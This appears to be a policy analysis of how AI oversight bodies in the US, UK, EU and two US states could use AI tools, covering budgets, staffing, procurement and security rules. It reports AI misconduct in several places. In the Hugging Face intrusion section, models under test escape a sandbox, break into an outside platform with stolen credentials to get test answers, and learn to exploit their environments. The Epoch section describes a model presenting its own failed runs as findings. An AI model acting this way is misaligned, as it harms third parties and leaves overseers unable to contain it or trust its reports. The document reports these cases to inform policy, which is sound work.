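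A model could save staff a lot of time on the replies. If 30 companies each sent a document as long as a novel, reading them all once would take about 3.6 million tokens, which would cost $36 even at $10 per million. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than cost. The AI Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets, so staff could not use a public chatbot. They could use GPT@EC only if the Commission had approved it, and each model behind it, for companies' confidential documents.

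Personal data is a second restriction. EU institutions have their own data protection law, which the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces. The supervisor also oversees the AI systems those institutions use, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). The AI Office can interview companies' employees and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Test logs may contain few real names, but interview transcripts and whistleblowers' messages are full of personal data, and a leak could cost someone a job.

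The supervisor began investigating the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 in 2021 and found in March 2024 that the contract didn't specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft collected and why. It closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission had made changes. The Commission kept using the software throughout, so the case is weak evidence of how long staff would wait for a new tool.

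The AI Office can also buy expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, divided among fields such as biological and chemical risks, hacking and loss of control. A contractor can choose its own AI tools and charge for the work, so the AI Office may get work done with AI without its staff logging in to a model. The contractor would still have to keep the companies' secrets.

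The EU AI Office has few staff for its task. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, put the total at about 145 people, roughly 35 of them working on the most powerful models, and the news site Forkast put it at about 165. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the evaluation unit. The Commission is adding 38 people. One researcher told Dagens PS that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 people, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030.

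The EU's fixed pay scales have slowed hiring, and the AI Office appears to have nothing like AISI's technical allowance. It also has no single budget figure comparable to AISI's £60 million, because the Commission pays for the Office's staff and projects from different parts of the EU budget. If the EU doesn't agree an annual budget in time, its institutions can still spend about a twelfth of the previous year's amount each month, so the AI Office, like AISI, is safe from an American-style shutdown.

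### California and New York

Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the new office must set up two reporting channels, including one that both developers and the public can use to report safety incidents. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the office has no reports yet.

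Neither California nor New York generally requires a tool to have FedRAMP certification, although vendors often offer it as evidence of security. In California, a department that wants generative AI must first assess the risk, sellers must disclose any generative AI in what they offer, and the state's Department of Technology advises on riskier purchases. New York's Office of Information Technology Services sets the state's AI policy, and agencies can buy through contracts negotiated by its Office of General Services.

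Both offices will receive reports that contain company secrets and security weaknesses, so they will face the American analyst's data problem with less technical help. The volume should be low, at least at first. A person can read a few dozen incident reports a year without AI, and would probably want to. The New York office may find models more useful for its other work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has broad powers to write rules, which usually means reading a great many public comments. A tool with a low security rating could handle those comments because they are public.

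### How the bodies compare

| Body | Money a year | Staff | Who clears an AI tool | Published use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million | Six teams | FedRAMP for cloud services, then Commerce | Three models reading test transcripts |
| AISI | £60 million (about $80 million), plus a share of £120 million | More than 100 technical | Its own department, with AISI's security engineers | Transcripts, and faults in its own platform |
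| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | About 145 to 165 | The Commission, under the data protection supervisor | No comparable case study |
| New York's new office | Starts in 2027 | Not yet known | State technology office and the department | None yet |
| California's emergency office | Part of the state budget | Not separate | The office, with the Department of Technology for riskier tools | No comparable case study |

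The most important missing data is clearance time, as none of these bodies appears to have published how long its staff wait between asking for an AI tool and using it. FedRAMP's final review now takes under 30 days, but that leaves out the provider's preparation and the agency's own decision. AISI tests models quickly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview six days after the model was announced. Staff tools may not arrive as quickly, because developers that want their models tested help arrange access, and no company has the same interest in getting a coding agent onto an analyst's laptop.

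Britain's lighter rules may not be the only reason for AISI's fuller record. AISI also has about eight times CAISI's money, and engineers who can build a spending control or a safe copy of their platform when they need one. With its present staff, CAISI might do no better under British rules, and AISI might have worked around FedRAMP by using its supercomputers and open-weight models.

The last column of the table partly measures willingness to publish. AISI writes up its engineering work so that others can copy it. CAISSI had stopped publishing its research by November, so its staff may use AI far more than outsiders can see.

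The bodies also do different jobs. AISI is a research organization, and when a model raised a false alarm about its platform, an engineer lost some time. The AI Office can fine a company, which may then challenge the decision in court. If a model misread a document and the mistake reached the decision, the Commission could lose the case. AI Office staff therefore have good reason to use AI more cautiously than AISI staff, even with the same tools and rules.

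## Is it the rules or the tools that limit use?

Comparing CAISSI with AISI cannot separate the effect of rules from the effects of money and staff. Better evidence comes from organizations that have tried AI models on their own work, from audits of federal agencies, and from CAISSI's troubled year.

People who blame the rules may mean any of three things.

| Version of the claim | What it says | What it predicts |
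|---|---|---|
| Strong | Rules alone decide how much AI labor overseers use | Offices under the same rules use about the same amount of AI. Use jumps when a rule changes and stays flat when only the models improve. |
| Middle | Rules decide for some kinds of work | Within one office, staff use AI freely on public documents and hardly at all on confidential logs. |
| Weak | Rules matter little beside capability, staff and leadership | Offices under the same rules differ widely. Lifting a rule changes little, and a rule gives way when leaders want the result. |

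"Rules" here means security, data and purchasing permissions, and the timing of budgets. Congress sets the size of CAISSI's appropriation each year, so that counts as a separate cause.

The strong version is the easiest to refute, because a single office that uses a lot of AI under the ordinary rules would disprove it. The middle version is harder to test because agencies don't publish figures on how one office's use varies with the sensitivity of the material.

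### How well models do an overseer's work

Rules can hold back only work that the tools could otherwise do. Epoch AI is a good comparison for CAISI because its staff also run benchmarks, analyze data and write reports, but it needs no government authorization to try a new model.

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders applied the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the items on the grading list. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work, and the items the models met may have been the easier ones, so the score does not mean the models could do 65% of the job.

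One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would have been serious in a testing center. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An overseer who trusted that result would have underestimated the models, the same error AISI found when it compared low and high token caps.

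Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference could bias the results if an office uses a model to grade model-written work.

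Epoch did partly automate one step of its daily work, making basic charts. It dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch had no federal rules in its way, and its use grew when a model became good enough at a task, as the weak version predicts.

OpenAI's figures cover far more work. The company estimated that in October its agents finished, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work. The table below adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

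The third column is a guess at the closest work in a testing center. The last column assumes that each job would take a person three hours, checking the agent's result takes one hour, and the person catches every failure and then redoes the whole job.

| Work at OpenAI | Finished unaided | Closest work for an overseer | Minutes saved per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Watching a long test for faults | 82 |
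| Answering technical questions | 72% | Finding out how a benchmark works | 70 |
| Communication | 69% | Drafting memos and summaries | 64 |
| Analysis | 58% | Sorting logs and failed attempts | 44 |
| Research infrastructure | 43% | Building evaluation software | 17 |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Starting a large batch of tests | 3 |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | Writing new test tasks | Loses 8 |
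| Code for running models | 25% | Hosting an open-weight model | Loses 15 |

The time saved is the success rate multiplied by 180 minutes, minus the 60 minutes of checking. An agent therefore has to succeed more than a third of the time before it saves anything. If checking took 30 minutes, every row would show a saving, so checking time matters about as much as the quality of the model.

On these assumptions, rules are not what limits the use of agents for the tasks in the last two rows. An analyst with every permission would still do better to write new test tasks herself. Rules could matter a lot for the first four rows, three of which involve reading or summarizing developers' confidential logs. The data rules may therefore be tightest on the work that agents do best, which fits the middle version.

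Whether the rules limit use also depends on how capable the tools are at the time. At March's 23% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, AI tools would have added 19 minutes to each of the analyst's jobs, while at October's 46% rate they would have saved her 23. A data rule that did her office no harm in the spring could therefore have become a binding constraint by the fall without being changed. Studies of federal AI use from 2024 or 2025 may be accurate and still mislead about 2026, because the tools then were too weak for many of the rules to matter.

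OpenAI's rates may not carry over to a government office. They are estimates and cover only the tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate, so the mix of tasks may have changed as the agents improved. The agents also worked in a company organized around them. In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organization, respondents still rated themselves better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. Much of an overseer's job is judgment of that kind. A conclusion that a model is dangerous or safe enough is also much harder to check in an hour than a chart.

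### What federal agencies say holds them back

For a July 2025 report on generative AI, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, questioned officials at 12 agencies. At 10 of them, officials said that existing federal policy, such as data privacy policy, could present obstacles to adoption. Officials also cited technical resources, budgets and the difficulty of keeping their own rules on appropriate use up to date.

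Saying that a policy "could present obstacles" is weaker than saying that it stopped a project. Adoption was also growing quickly at the time. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the report, generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282 in a year, and all AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110. These figures count projects, not how much anyone used them. Most were still in a preliminary phase, according to Nextgov's *Agency AI use doubled in 2024, GAO finds* (2025).

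Staff shortages caused some of the problems with rules. Officials told GAO that a lack of money and technical talent had hindered the writing of internal AI policies. An employee of such an agency would say that the rules forbid her to use a tool because no policy allows it yet, while her chief information officer would say that the agency has nobody to write the policy. Both would be right, so the cause recorded in a survey would depend on which of them answered it.

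The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is the clearest counterexample to the strong claim that these barriers prevent use. GAO reported that the department faced nearly all of them: it had trouble complying with federal policies, finding money and technical resources, acquiring generative AI tools, hiring AI staff and securing sensitive data. Yet the department's internal tool, VA GPT, has more than 95,000 users, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). They report saving two to three hours a week, which would equal the working time of roughly 4,750 to 7,100 full-time employees. People who choose to use a tool may overrate it, so the true saving is probably smaller. But the barriers did not keep the tool from tens of thousands of people who handle sensitive records.

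The VA's other figures show that heavy use doesn't guarantee good results. An automated decision-support system helped cut the average time to process a claim from 141 days to 81. The department reported 94% accuracy when it counted each issue in a claim separately, but only 83% when it counted whole claims. If each issue were right 94% of the time and errors were independent, a claim with three issues would be entirely right 83% of the time. By the same arithmetic, an overseer's report with ten findings, each 94% likely to be right, would have a 54% chance of containing no errors.

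Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than double the previous year's total. In April 2025, between the two counts, OMB issued a memo telling agencies to remove barriers to AI. If the old rules had been the main limit, growth should have sped up, but the number of uses at the 11 agencies GAO reviewed had already grown by 94% the year before, so the pace hardly changed. This is only a rough test, because the two sets of agencies differ, agencies decide for themselves what counts as one use, and some of the 2025 entries must have begun before the memo.

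An inventory, however carefully compiled, also lists only the uses that went ahead. It omits requests that a security office turned down and requests that analysts never made because they knew the answer would be no. An entry from Commerce or NIST can show that staff use AI for some purpose, but not how much more they would use it under other rules.

Large agencies, including the VA, NASA and the departments of Health and Human Services and Justice, account for most of the uses in operation, while small ones are still running pilots. This difference between agencies under the same rules counts against the claim that rules alone limit use. But the rules could still explain it, because getting a tool approved costs about the same whether 20 people or 95,000 will use it. If the paperwork took $200,000 of staff time, it would cost the VA about $2 per user and a 20-person team $10,000 per user.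 That could be prohibitive for a small office. CAISI can share the cost when it uses a tool that the whole Commerce Department has approved, but it would have to bear the cost alone for a specialist tool that reads test transcripts.

GAO looked at purchasing in a separate report in April 2026. Its staff analyzed 44 AI contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed procurement officials, as FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says* described. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* lists six areas in which agencies had difficulty:

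- finding experts on the subject;
- protecting the government's data and intellectual property rights;
- traditional timetables and forms of contract;
- defining requirements and contract terms;
- testing early and evaluating continuously;
- pricing and overall cost.

Only the third is plainly a matter of rules, and the others are mostly a matter of skill. The Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share some outputs of a mapping model with its state partners because it had not obtained the data rights when it signed the contract, though no rule prevented it from asking for them. Officials at all the agencies GAO selected said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. A missing rule was the problem at four agencies, which were not ready to share what they had learned because their policies did not require them to collect it.

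All 44 contracts predate GSA's near-free AI offers and OMB's current purchasing memo. They were signed in a harder market for buyers than the one the analyst faces now, though the shortage of experts probably persists.

### CAISSI's leaders and the halt to its reports

Leadership turnover caused CAISI more trouble in 2026 than procurement did. A former Anthropic researcher became director in April, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the center still had no permanent leader, the head of NIST was also its acting director, and other staff had left.

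The center also lost control of what it could tell the public. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Within a week the page had disappeared from the department's website without explanation, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). On June 9 Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that White House officials had ordered the removal (also published by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The same people said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the June executive order.

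The halt had critics in both industry and Congress. OpenAI talked to officials about preserving the center's power. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's public reports on DeepSeek had helped developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The halt was not total, since the center's July assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is public. But in August members of Congress were still asking why the reports had stopped.

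The halt is evidence about what AI labor can achieve. If a coding agent let the center finish twice as many evaluations, the number of reports that outside researchers could read might not change, because a decision at the White House sets it. Lifting every restriction on tools would not change it either. The halt is not evidence about how much AI the staff use. Ramkumar's sources said that the center was still evaluating models internally and working with other agencies, and an analyst needs to sort logs for a classified memo as much as for a public report.

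The missing director probably does affect the tools, but indirectly. Someone senior would have to negotiate with five companies over which models may read their logs, and an acting director who also runs NIST has little time for it. No rule forbids such agreements, so a survey would be unlikely to list their absence among the obstacles. (Records that a developer never hands over are a separate limit, which no permission inside the government can lift.)

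### The recruitment explanation

In July, however, Kratsios told lawmakers that the center's main difficulty was recruiting testers who could earn far more in industry. He wanted an organization that could attract talented people for "tours of duty" and, according to FedScoop, said this would take resources.

This explains why the center is small, but it explains less well why the existing staff would use little AI, if they do, because a shortage of people normally makes tools more attractive. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the government's main health insurance programs, has about 500 fraud investigators and processes 4 million to 5 million claims a day, or about 9,000 per investigator. It runs about 250 models a day to decide which claims deserve attention. An official there told a conference in May that she could do more with AI "the longer leash I get", which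 suggests that permission still limits her use of AI, although she already uses it a great deal.

The Internal Revenue Service shows the opposite effect. It had 126 AI uses in the summer of 2025 but lost 63 employees who worked on AI, and GAO warned that this undermined its ability to build and run more. The two cases are consistent if the effect depends on which staff leave, since an agency that loses investigators has more need for AI, while one that loses engineers is less able to set it up. Most of CAISSI's staff are closer to engineers than to investigators, and building test software is a large part of their job. A small center like this should be an eager user of AI agents, so its size alone does not explain low use.

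Recruitment problems and rules can also make each other worse. A specialist who came for a one-year tour and waited six months for a security clearance would have only half the tour left for classified work. Limited tools might also put some people off. By mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. A researcher who moved from there to CAISI would have to work with whatever Commerce had approved. Neither Kratsios nor the news reports mention anyone turning down a job for this reason, and pay is surely the larger obstacle.

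### The same model under different rules

Comparing two groups that use the same model under different rules comes closest to an experiment, since the model's ability is the same for both. The government created such a comparison in 2026, when civilian agencies could use Claude again after a judge blocked the February order, while the Defense Department was removing it.

The two groups differed for a reason unrelated to Claude's quality, so the rule was clearly what limited the Defense Department's use of Claude. It may not have limited the department's use of AI overall, because the department reached agreements with eight other companies in May. Measuring the effect on AI labor would require figures for the department's total AI use before and after the rule, which it has not published.

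The loss also depends on how far the barred model is ahead of the next best one, and Epoch's scores give a rough estimate of that gap. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%, so an office doing work like Epoch's tests would have lost little beyond the effort of switching if either had been barred. In November, the gap between their successors was 17 points, so the office would have lost a good deal if the stronger model had been barred.

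In October, OpenAI's government service still had fewer features than its full product, a gap that FedRAMP's older rules encouraged. But CAISSI could not afford to use even the full product as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do. If staff used agents heavily, the budget would limit them before the missing features did. The missing features might be the first limit on moderate use, at perhaps $100 a person a day.

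The best evidence for the middle version comes from Britain, where the same people faced different rules for different material. The government's code-checking exercise began with public code, partly because it needed little extra review, and left private code for a second phase. The models were no worse at reading private code, so the difference in review determined the order of the work. The review seems to have delayed the work on private code rather than prevented it, so the rule limited use during those months but possibly not afterwards.

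### When leaders want the result

In April, news reports said that the NSA had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, was then phasing out Anthropic's products, but the phase-out still had months to run, so the agency may not have broken any rule. The NSA's job includes finding software flaws, at which Mythos was unusually good, and its director had the standing to insist on using it.

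FedRAMP's priority list for AI is a milder example. Federal chief information officers asked for AI services to go first, but nobody waived a requirement. ChatGPT Enterprise received its certification about four months after joining the list, although the requirements had also become easier, so the request doesn't fully explain the speed.

Cases like these support the weak version less than they seem to, because a rule that a determined leader can get around may still block offices without such a leader. Suppose an office could use a tool if either the rule were removed or a powerful official obtained an exception. An office with such an official, like the NSA, is free of the rule in practice. An office without one is held back by both the rule and the lack of a leader, since changing either would be enough to let it use the tool. The importance of leadership at the NSA therefore doesn't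 show that rules are harmless at CAISI, and it may show that they matter more there.

CAISI may be about to gain influential sponsors. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center in the spring, and in October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the closer ties could lead officials to alter or mute the center's findings, while others thought the ties might bring it more prominence and money. The move might also give the center someone who could press Commerce to let the analyst put her logs into a coding agent. However, Cairncross is one of the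 officials who told the center to stop publishing, so the public might never see the analyst's findings.

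## Which rules could be changed, and what would be lost?

A White House sponsor might get the analyst an exception, but only a change in the rules would help offices without a sponsor. The rules that slow her down also protect secrets, continuity, fair competition and Congress's control of public money, so any change would weaken some of that protection.

### What the rules protect

Security checks on suppliers exist partly because attackers have reached agencies through trusted companies. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, hackers hid a backdoor in software updates that agencies then installed. Hackers later stole code and technical specifications from F5, which makes networking equipment, and Lawfare warned that the material could help hackers design new attacks for years. An AI company that held a testing center's logs would also be an attractive target.

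Rules on certified funds and portable data make it less likely that a tool will stop halfway through a job, or that an office will be unable to leave its vendor. The competition rules are more flexible than their reputation suggests. They rest on a 1984 law that lets any qualified company make an offer, with certain exceptions. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) found that agencies had used an authorized exception in 23 of the 177 contract actions it examined. An overseer has its own reason to want competition, since awarding a contract without it to a company the overseer tests would look like a favor.

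Annual appropriations let Congress reconsider each program and stop the ones it dislikes. An overseer with guaranteed funding could continue its work despite lawmakers' mistaken objections, but it could also ignore valid ones, which would be dangerous.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could exploit software flaws. It had loosened their safeguards to measure their full ability, and the test environment was supposed to have no internet access. According to Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026), the models had access to only a handful of services, but one of these had a flaw that nobody knew about, and they used it to get out through OpenAI's research network. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data,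 might hold answers to the test, broke in partly with stolen credentials, and took the solutions from a database. OpenAI said the evidence suggested that the models were trying to complete the test rather than to do harm.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. An internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. After that alert, the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

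A person has to act on a chat model's bad advice before it does harm, but an agent with credentials can act before anyone reads its reasoning, and it can keep trying. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counted more than 17,000 recorded events. Many of the actions failed, but there were enough for a few to succeed.

The analyst's log-sorting agent would have its ordinary safeguards and a more routine task, so the intrusion is a poor guide to how it would behave. But OpenAI also found that, during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken. An agent on a government machine, with only some of the permissions it needs, would encounter many broken tools. The center's Cyber team also runs the kind of test that went wrong at OpenAI.

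### Faster clearance for small teams

A department could sign a provisional authorization, perhaps for 90 days, to let a team of 20 try a tool. FedRAMP's entry-level Class A already offers providers something similar, and the change would need no new law. It would make the department's own signature easier to get, which can take longer than the trial. For example, the vendor US AI's $1 trials last two weeks, so a team that has to wait three months for a signature can't easily use one.

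A team's size is a poor measure of risk, because an intruder needs only one account, and an agent that serves 20 people may hold the same credentials as one that serves 20,000. Limiting what the tool can access would protect the department better than limiting how many people use it. The authorization should also expire automatically, or trials will become permanent through neglect.

FedRAMP has been speeding up approval while tightening the duties that follow it. Providers must begin reducing the risk from the most serious exposed flaws within two or four days. FedRAMP had planned to make its newer vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028, but concluded that a directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ruled out such a slow change. Its director, Pete Waterman, said he did not want companies that can't fix dangerous flaws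 within days in the federal marketplace. These strict deadlines are reasonable after July, but they are harder on small firms, including those that might build a specialist transcript reader.

### Clearance by what an agent may do

In the FedScoop commentary *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, the consultant Gleb Tsipursky proposes grading controls by what an AI system can access and change.

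| Level | What the AI may do | Main controls | The analyst's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Read approved information and propose outputs | Ordinary data and accuracy checks; a person acts | A model suggests why each attempt failed |
| Bounded | Take reversible actions in a closed environment | Short-lived credentials, minimal access, full logs | An agent runs scripts on copies of the logs |
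| Consequential | Run code in live systems, contact outsiders, alter important records | Independent testing, strong isolation, constant monitoring | An agent can reach the evaluation servers and an outside debugging service |

Every contract for an agent would include an "authority statement" listing the agent's credentials, its network reach and the actions it may take without approval. Officials would approve any increase in that authority as carefully as they approve access to a sensitive system. The analyst would probably get her advisory model sooner, and she could ask for an agent with limited authority without defending the riskiest version of it.

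The intrusion that Tsipursky cites as a reason for the ladder also exposes a gap in it. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment, roughly the bounded level. The ladder's levels are based on the authority an agency grants, but a capable agent may obtain more. Tsipursky asks for independent security testing only at the consequential level, so an agency might approve a bounded agent whose boundary nobody had tested. The analyst's logs add another risk, because models under test wrote much of the text, and a transcript could contain instructions that hijack the agent reading it. Testing should therefore cover isolation at the bounded level too, which would use up some of the time the ladder saves.

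### Money that lasts longer

Money that lasts several years would help Commerce's export-control bureau more than its testing center, which draws on NIST money that never expires. The center would gain more if Congress approved its money a year in advance, as it does for veterans' health care, because the center could then keep placing orders during a shutdown. But lawmakers would have to estimate the center's needs even further ahead and would find it harder to change course.

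A shared fund is another way around the annual cycle, and the center has already used one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the center's funding this year at about $15 million, including its appropriation and money from a two-year, $10 million loan from GSA's Technology Modernization Fund. The fund's project page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, dates the start of the investment to July 2024. The fund has transferred the whole sum, but NIST had legally committed only about $6.2 million of it. The page lists no schedule delay, so NIST may have planned to spend slowly, but the uncommitted $3.8 million still suggests that new money does not turn into work quickly.

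The center also has to find money for the repayments. When NIST borrowed, the fund normally asked agencies to repay at least half, usually within five years. On those terms, the center would repay a $10 million loan at $1 million to $2 million a year, up to a fifth of its appropriation. Representative Haley Stevens welcomed the loan in 2024 but said AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations" (FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*).

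The fund also depends on Congress. Its authority to make new investments lapsed in December 2025, which froze nearly $200 million, according to FedScoop's *Congress tees up spending package to extend TMF authorization through September*. Congress revived it, but the September stopgap law extended it only to December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes Stopgap Funding Bill With Key Tech Program Extensions*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pass S.3306/H.R.2985* (2026) urges a longer renewal. The White House proposes letting agencies transfer up to $100 million a year of uncommitted money into the fund, which would give Congress less direct control over where that money goes.

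The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) pays for AI agents. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) describes a $17.3 million project at the State Department whose agents will handle help-desk work and research, with a person reviewing every automated decision. State expects to save staff time worth about $15 million in the first year. An overseer that used agents to run more evaluations might save nothing, and would then have to repay the loan from its ordinary budget. The fund does not require savings, though, and 37 of the 68 projects that GAO reviewed were not expected to produce any.

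Congress could also give inference its own line in the budget. Tokens would no longer compete with salaries inside NIST's research account, and lawmakers could see what AI labor costs. But NIST would have to choose the amount about two years ahead, while agents' token use and the price of tokens can each change severalfold in a year. A $1 million line could prove far too small or far too large, and any surplus would be harder to move. A guaranteed minimum for tokens, with freedom to spend more, would carry less risk.

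### Fees on developers

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The institute wants larger appropriations and a NIST foundation, which would require legislation. Others would fund the center by charging the industry.

In July, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed that developers fund the staff and computing of a new standards body (Claims Journal, 2026). He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's (Lawfare). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing in July with its funding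 undecided.

Under a New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must pay proportionate shares of the cost of the state's new office, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. In California, a proposed ballot measure would have created a commission costing tens of millions of dollars a year, generally funded by registration fees, assessments and penalties (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). Relying on penalties is the most questionable part, because a commission that needs fines to pay its staff has a reason to impose them.

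A private body could also avoid much of the delay described so far. It could buy a coding agent as any company does, without a warranted contracting officer or an appropriation, and it could pay market salaries. But it would need the government's permission to use classified information, and much of its best evidence might be classified. The Cato Institute points out that the SEC has taken more and more control of FINRA's work. A private AI regulator that could keep companies out of the market would probably be supervised in the same way, and some of the delay would return.

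The main objection to fees is that they would make the center financially dependent on the companies it tests. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which take fees from the issuers they rate and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would give independent members a majority on the board and charge the companies that supply computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. Charging suppliers would reduce any one developer's influence over the budget, but Google and Microsoft would keep some because they both supply computing power and develop models that the center tests.

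A fee set by law is safer than free access, because a developer can't withdraw a fee it owes. Neither arrangement guarantees that the overseer will see the models, since companies now grant access release by release. Nguyen and her colleagues would put multiyear money and model access into the same agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly end one of them. This suits a private body better than the center, which would need a law before it could add companies' money to its appropriation.

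### Open-weight models on government hardware

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack logs with leading models through their developers' paid services. The services' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before they need it.

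The analyst has almost the same problem. If she used an open-weight model on the center's own computers, she would need no cloud certification or contract for tokens, her logs would not reach a developer's rival, and no company could withdraw the model. Her department would still have to sign an authorization, and the center would need processors and engineers to run them. If it rented the processors from a commercial cloud, that cloud would need clearance.

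The drawback is a weaker model. AISI put the gap on hacking tasks at four to seven months. Such a gap may hardly matter for finding suspicious passages in a transcript, which small models already do. It could matter a great deal for longer tasks, where agents became worth using because their success rate jumped between March and October. An office whose model was seven months behind could do everything the rules allow and still get nothing useful from its agent on those tasks.

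TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) noted that GLM-5.2 is also Chinese. Hugging Face hosts open models from all over the world and still chose this one for urgent work, which suggests that the alternatives were less suitable. Running it on isolated machines keeps prompts from going to China but does not rule out a hidden flaw in the weights, such as one that makes the model write insecure code only in certain circumstances. The center would also have to tell American developers that a Chinese model was reading their secrets, and some might object however good the isolation was.

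CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 by July 8, eight days before Hugging Face described using it as a tool. Thomas suggests a public registry of open-weight models, including foreign ones, that have passed government-funded tests, so that agencies would not each have to repeat them. But under his proposal, companies would have to attest that they had not altered a model to weaken its safeguards, and an office that reads attack code might need one with weaker safeguards.

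### Several suppliers at once

Clearing two or three companies' models in advance protects against a ban, a price rise or a badly timed outage, and makes it easier to keep one developer's logs away from a particular rival. It needs no new law, but it adds paperwork, because each supplier needs its own permissions, and gives hackers more potential targets, because each supplier may hold government data.

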